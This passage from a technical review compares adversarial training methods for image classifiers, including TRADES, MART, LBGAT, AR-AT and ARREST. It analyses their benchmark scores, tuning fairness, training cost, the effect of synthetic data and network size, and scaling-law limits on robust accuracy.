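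Unequal tuning is also a concern in the main comparison. Waseda and colleagues ran TRADES, MART and LBGAT at their default settings but chose the strength of AR-AT's penalty separately for each network. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the chosen strength gave 2.6 points more accuracy under 20-step PGD than the strength that suited ResNet-18. Cui and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 for LBGAT, while AR-AT and ARREST use 0.0005. Equal tuning might narrow AR-AT's lead over LBGAT, which is only 0.9 points of Sum on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100 with the larger network.

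**Weight averaging.** Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) builds the final network from the average of the weights at several points in training. AR-AT with SWA has the best Sum in three of the four settings, but the other methods in the table didn't get the same treatment. With WideResNet-34-10, it changed AR-AT's scores as follows:

| Dataset | AR-AT | AR-AT with SWA | Change in Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
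| CIFAR-10 | 90.89% / 50.77% | 90.06% / 54.03% | +2.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.51% / 24.18% | 72.37% / 27.31% | +2.99 |

On both datasets, SWA raises AR-AT's Sum by more than AR-AT leads LBGAT without it. Averaging helps other methods too. In published scores listed by Waseda and colleagues, it raises the robust accuracy of NuAT2, a faster form of adversarial training, from 51.27% to 54.76% on CIFAR-10. LBGAT could well gain as much from averaging.

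Wang, Ye and colleagues recognise that comparing a plain method with one that uses such additions isn't completely fair. For one comparison, they therefore built RAAT on top of ReBAT, an existing method with weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, this version was 0.7 points more accurate than ReBAT on clean images and 0.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Adding each of the four methods to the same base would separate their effects from those of averaging.

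### TRADES and MART in recent papers

Two papers from 2026 provide new baselines. Wang, Ye and colleagues averaged three runs of each method. Kozyra and Reinert trained without data augmentation, the usual random crops and horizontal flips of the training images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

| Source | Dataset and network | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% | 77.93% / 46.70% |
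| Wang, Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 82.78% / 50.89% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 49.83% / 25.00% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.51% / 27.71% | 56.84% / 27.97% |
| Kozyra and Reinert | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no augmentation | 66.03% / 17.80% | 67.07% / 18.90% | 64.07% / 18.40% |

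AT compares better with TRADES in the scores of Wang, Ye and colleagues than in the main comparison. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their AT network is 4.3 points more robust than the one in the main comparison, and TRADES leads it by 0.9 points instead of 6.1. AT has a higher Sum than TRADES in three of their four settings and the same Sum in the other, whereas it has a lower Sum in all four settings of the main comparison. The choice of checkpoint is a likely reason, because AT overfits more than TRADES.

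The stronger AT baseline also weakens the robustness case for clean guidance. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, LBGAT and AR-AT are almost four points more robust than AT in the main comparison, but about 1.7 points less robust than the AT network of Wang, Ye and colleagues. Their clean accuracy is still 9 to 11 points higher than that network's. Scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable, but these suggest that much of the robustness gain over AT on CIFAR-100 is due to a weak baseline.

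As in the earlier reruns, MART has the lowest clean accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it is 5.6 points less accurate than TRADES on clean images and only 0.5 points more accurate under attack.

The low scores in the last row show how much training settings can change a baseline's accuracy. When Kozyra and Reinert trained TRADES, its AutoAttack accuracy was 34.4% with augmentation and 22.0% without. This 12.4-point difference is larger than any gap in robust accuracy between methods in the main comparison. Augmentation isn't the only cause of the low scores, since even 34.4% is well below the 47.62% from Wang, Ye and colleagues. Another difference is that Kozyra and Reinert used Adam instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent.

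A weak baseline can make an added regulariser look useful when it isn't. Kozyra and Reinert's TASER penalises a network's sensitivity to changes that make an image less typical of the training data. In their experiments, adding TASER to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation but lowered it by 8.7 points with full augmentation. They present the method as a proof of concept for adversarial training.

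### Training time

Published timings are hard to combine because they come from different networks and machines. The table therefore gives each method's training time relative to AT in the same set of measurements:

| Method | Time relative to AT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.11 | Kozyra and Reinert |
| TRADES | 1.43 | Zhou and colleagues |
| TRADES | 1.51 | Waseda and colleagues |
| MART | 1.09 | Kozyra and Reinert |
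| LBGAT | 1.03 | Mi and colleagues |
| LBGAT | 1.50 | Waseda and colleagues |
| AR-AT | 1.15 | Waseda and colleagues |
| ARREST, both stages | 0.30 | Zhou and colleagues |

The estimates for TRADES and LBGAT vary widely. Waseda and colleagues attribute their high figures to the KL attack, but the clean response it needs doesn't change during the attack and has to be computed only once. Code that recomputes it at every step would be much slower, which may explain the range for TRADES. The LBGAT timing is also noisy, with a standard deviation larger than its mean.

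ARREST needs the least compute of these methods, even including its standard training. We can estimate this roughly by counting passes, where one pass means going forward and backward through the network. Standard training needs one pass per image in each epoch, while AT with ten attack steps needs 11, so a hundred epochs of AT take 1,100 passes per image. ARREST takes 100 for standard training and about 220 for its 20 epochs of finetuning. The total of 320 is 29% of AT's, not counting some forward passes that ARREST uses to compute the features.

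The measured ratio of 0.30 compares ARREST's 120 total epochs with 120 epochs of AT. Against 100 epochs of AT, it would be about 0.35. Standard training took 45% of ARREST's time, so anyone who already has a suitable clean-trained network can save nearly half of that time.

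## Larger images, more training data and larger models

The CIFAR comparisons use 32×32-pixel images and only 50,000 training examples. There are fewer results on more detailed images, and some of them rank the methods differently. With millions of additional training images, the choice of penalty matters much less than the amount of data and the size of the network.

### Tiny ImageNet

Cui and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on Tiny ImageNet, after shrinking its images from 64 by 64 pixels to 32 by 32:

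| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 30.65% | 6.81% |
| TRADES (β=6) | 38.51% | 13.48% |
| LBGAT | 36.50% | 14.00% |
| LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) | 47.80% | 14.31% |
| LBGAT+TRADES (α=6) | 39.26% | 16.42% |

With α = 0, LBGAT is 9.3 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images, which fits its large gain on CIFAR-100. Its lead under PGD is only 0.8 points, or 83 of 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack reduced a 2.1-point lead to 0.2, so the 0.8-point lead could easily disappear under AutoAttack here too. The 2.9-point lead with α = 6 is more credible, but that version is less than a point more accurate than TRADES on clean images.

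Plain LBGAT and the α = 0 version have the same training loss, yet their clean accuracies differ by 11.3 points, compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100. The gap widens as the task gets harder. This supports the earlier inference that the α = 0 version uses the TRADES attack, because that attack's effect should grow with the number of clean images the student misclassifies.

All these scores are low. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same architecture reached 57.17% clean accuracy and 18.02% under AutoAttack after adversarial finetuning with no penalty. Shrinking the images removes three quarters of the pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

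### Imagenette

Waseda and colleagues tested five methods on Imagenette with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.58% | 52.25% | 136.83 |
| TRADES | 79.21% | 53.98% | 133.19 |
| MART | 84.07% | 59.89% | 143.96 |
| LBGAT | 80.80% | 50.42% | 131.22 |
| AR-AT | 88.66% | 59.28% | 147.94 |

MART does far better here than on CIFAR. It beats TRADES by 4.9 points on clean images and 5.9 under AutoAttack, and it is about as robust as AR-AT. Its 0.6-point lead over AR-AT is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.8 points for a robust accuracy near 60% on Imagenette's 3,925 test images. MART may do better on Imagenette because the dataset has fewer than a fifth as many training images as CIFAR-10. Overfitting is a bigger problem with so little data, and MART overfitted less than AT and TRADES in its original experiments.

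LBGAT comes last, but the test was hardly fair to it. Its gradients exploded (grew too large for normal training) at the default learning rate of 0.1, so Waseda and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01. LBGAT's squared error may have contributed, because its gradient grows with the gap between the two networks' logits, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy on a logit never exceeds 1. An intermediate learning rate or gradient clipping might have given a better result. The score is better evidence that LBGAT needs retuning on new data than that clean guidance fails on larger images. AR-AT also uses clean guidance and has the highest clean accuracy in the table.

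### Full ImageNet

Neither Tiny ImageNet nor Imagenette is a good substitute for full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers usually crop ImageNet images to 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. Tiny ImageNet has many classes, but its images had no more detail than CIFAR's in the LBGAT experiments. Imagenette has detailed images, but only ten easy classes and less than 1% as many training images as full ImageNet. A method could do well on both and still do poorly at separating a thousand similar classes in detailed photographs.

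*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 29 robust networks for full ImageNet, tested with a budget of 4/255. None comes from the papers that introduced TRADES, MART, LBGAT, ARREST or AR-AT. The table doesn't give the training losses, so some of these networks may still have been trained with a penalty on disagreement. The ARREST paper tests its method only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

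Recent work also tends to use small images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a module for use with AT, TRADES and MART, and tests it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

The ImageNet table does show large effects of network size. Each pair below comes from a single paper:

| Smaller network | Clean / robust | Larger network | Clean / robust |
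|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.92% / 25.32% | ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 34.96% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.72% / 49.46% | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% / 57.70% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design, and both versions in the table have a modified first stage. In each pair, the larger network is more accurate on clean images and under attack.

Architecture is also an obstacle to using AR-AT on ImageNet. The 16 most robust entries all use ConvNeXt or Transformer designs, which normally use layer normalisation, while AR-AT depends on separate batch normalisation layers. ARREST would be easier to try because networks already trained on clean ImageNet images are widely available, so its first stage of training could be skipped.

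Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images at this scale. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with clean-trained networks of the same architectures, and the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The clean-trained networks that came from the torchvision library were trained with the original recipe instead of a later, improved one, so the gap to the best clean-trained versions is probably larger.

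### Millions of synthetic images

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR comes from diffusion models, which generate new images by gradually removing noise. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a typical setup. Its generator for CIFAR uses no outside data and can produce tens of millions of labelled images. With a 30% share of real images on CIFAR-10, each epoch uses 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones, so an epoch takes the same time whether the pool holds one million generated images or 50 million. With a larger pool, the network sees each generated image less often and has less opportunity to memorise it.

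The training loss in that paper is TRADES, with β = 5 on CIFAR. This makes it possible to compare the effect of the penalty with the effects of data and network size, using the CIFAR-100 scores on RobustBench. The alternative penalty is the decoupled KL loss, the modified KL divergence from Cui, Tian and colleagues. Each cell in the middle columns gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

| What changes | Before | After | Gain in points |
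|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, from TRADES to decoupled KL | 72.58% / 38.83% | 73.85% / 39.18% | 1.27 / 0.35 |
| Network, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | 72.58% / 38.83% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 2.64 / 3.84 |
| Data, from no synthetic images to 50 million | 65.76% / 31.91% | 73.85% / 39.18% | 8.09 / 7.27 |

The first row compares the two penalties on WideResNet-28-10 with 50 million synthetic images each. The new penalty adds a third of a point under AutoAttack, while the larger network adds ten times as much. Additional data has the largest effect. Both networks in the last row were trained with the decoupled KL loss, but the one without synthetic data is the deeper WideResNet-34-10, so network size can't explain the gain. Other training settings may account for some of it.

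The two penalties also give similar results on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy for TRADES with WideResNet-28-10, compared with 92.16% and 67.73% for the decoupled KL loss.

LBGAT's most robust entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard also uses weight perturbation, and has 62.99% clean accuracy and 31.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best TRADES network with synthetic data is 12.2 points more accurate on clean images and 11.5 points more under attack. The LBGAT network is smaller and used no synthetic images, so this gap doesn't show that TRADES is the better penalty. The leaderboard has no LBGAT network trained on synthetic CIFAR-100 images, so it can't show whether a clean teacher would still help with that much data.

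In the CIFAR-10 table, networks trained with the same penalty can differ widely in robust accuracy. The original TRADES network ranks 64th, with 53.08%. Four of the top ten networks also use the TRADES loss, including the first, which has 73.71%. The 20.6-point difference comes from more data, larger networks and better training settings.

### Whether the details of the penalty still matter

More data also changes how strong the penalty should be. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reports that with large networks and generated data, lowering TRADES's β to 3 or 4 raises clean accuracy and hardly changes accuracy under AutoAttack. A smaller β clearly lowered robustness in the original TRADES experiments. Replacing KL divergence with squared error and using a fairly small β raised clean accuracy significantly, with similar or better robustness.

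Giving some images more weight can still help. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) compares TRADES with a reweighted version on CIFAR-10. Both used WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images:

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 63.03% |
| Reweighted TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 64.31% |

Reweighting adds 1.5 points under PGD and 1.3 under AutoAttack. This is better than GAIRAT, which gained under PGD but lost heavily under AutoAttack. The gain from reweighting is still smaller than the effect of training conditions, since the TRADES network with the same architecture on RobustBench is 4.3 points more robust than the baseline here.

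Two of the methods on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard combine a clean-trained classifier with a robust one at test time, instead of using the clean-trained network as a teacher. MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy this way. Compared with the best single network, it gains 7.9 points on clean images and loses 0.9 under attack. However, every prediction requires running two large networks, whereas LBGAT and ARREST discard the clean-trained network after training.

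### ARREST with additional images

Suzuki and colleagues combined ARREST with robust self-training on CIFAR-10. Half of each batch consisted of additional images. The classification loss was the average of the cross-entropies on the clean and the attacked image, and finetuning took 100 epochs instead of 20.

| Training | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | No | 87.14% | 44.04% |
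| ARREST | No | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.62% | 54.81% |
| ARREST with robust self-training | Yes | 93.17% | 55.73% |

With additional images, ARREST still beats the AT baseline, but its lead shrinks from 3.1 to 1.6 points on clean images and from 6.2 to 0.9 points under AutoAttack. The AT baseline without additional images was weak, which exaggerates the drop under AutoAttack.

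The robust self-training baseline isn't very strong either. The original network, trained on these additional images with the TRADES loss, has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Its Sum is 149.22, compared with 148.90 for ARREST with robust self-training. With the same additional images, ARREST therefore has 3.5 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 3.8 points less robustness, which may be a useful exchange but doesn't improve the Sum.

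With additional training images, ARREST's clean accuracy comes within 2.2 points of the 95.37% that the standard network reached without them. The images would help a standard network too, so the gap would be wider if both were trained on them.

### Weight perturbation and weight averaging

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and weight averaging change how training handles the network's weights, so they can be added to any of the four losses. Suppose two networks both have a training loss of 0.10, but a small, harmful shift in the weights raises it to 0.50 for one and 0.12 for the other. Ordinary training rates the two networks equally, but AWP favours the second because it computes the loss after such a shift. A network whose loss is stable under these shifts is expected to do better on new images too.

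A common alternative to stochastic weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

With τ = 0.995, a given set of weights loses half its influence after about 138 updates. Keeping this average adds very little computation to training.

On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, LBGAT with AWP is 2.4 points more accurate on clean images than LBGAT with α = 6 and 1.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Some of this gain may come from a larger α, because the file name of the model with AWP suggests that α was 9. LBGAT with AWP is also more accurate than the network from the original AWP paper, by 2.6 points on clean images and 2.3 under AutoAttack. Clean guidance and weight perturbation therefore seem to complement each other, at least without additional data.

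AWP helps less when more training data is available. On CIFAR-10 without additional images, the AWP network's robust accuracy is 3.1 points higher than the original TRADES network's. With additional images, AWP has 60.04% robust accuracy and the original robust self-training network has 59.53%, a lead of 0.5 points. One would expect this if AWP works mainly by reducing overfitting, which is less of a problem with more data.

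The benefit of averaging seems to depend on network size. For AR-AT with ResNet-18, averaging changed Sum by −0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and +0.6 on CIFAR-100, much less than with WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can memorise more of the training set, so averaging may help them more.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They kept the loss fixed, using TRADES with β = 5 and weight averaging throughout. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

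L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full formula, B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

With good synthetic images, the best use of more compute is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. For 100 times the compute, one version of the formula gives a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With the worst image generator, the network should be about 29 times as large and the dataset only 3.5 times as large, because poor images add little.

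The formula also indicated that the previous record network was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. This 0.9-point gain is about twice the difference between TRADES and the decoupled KL loss on CIFAR-10. With more compute, they reached the current record of 73.71%.

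Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and compute. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The exact limit is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but scaling alone looks impractical.

Part of the limit comes from the attack itself. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. Some looked like a different class, and others showed no clear object. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, they would average about 90.5%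 on the full test set, close to the predicted limit. Three people from one team are a small sample, but with this result the earlier objection about excessive invariance also applies at a budget of 8/255. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also produce invalid images.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also studied scaling laws for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues describe it as a smaller study that doesn't account for the quality of synthetic data.

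*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in network size, largely regardless of the training method. But that figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than gradient attacks. WideResNet-34-10, a fairly large network, still gets 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after standard training. A larger network helps against worst-case attacks only if it is trained adversarially.

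Because Bartoldson and colleagues used only TRADES, their formula can't predict how LBGAT or ARREST would scale. A clean teacher might give the same advantage at every size, or the advantage might shrink as data grows, as it did for ARREST with additional images. Training TRADES and LBGAT on one, ten and 50 million synthetic images, with the same network and weight averaging, would distinguish these possibilities.
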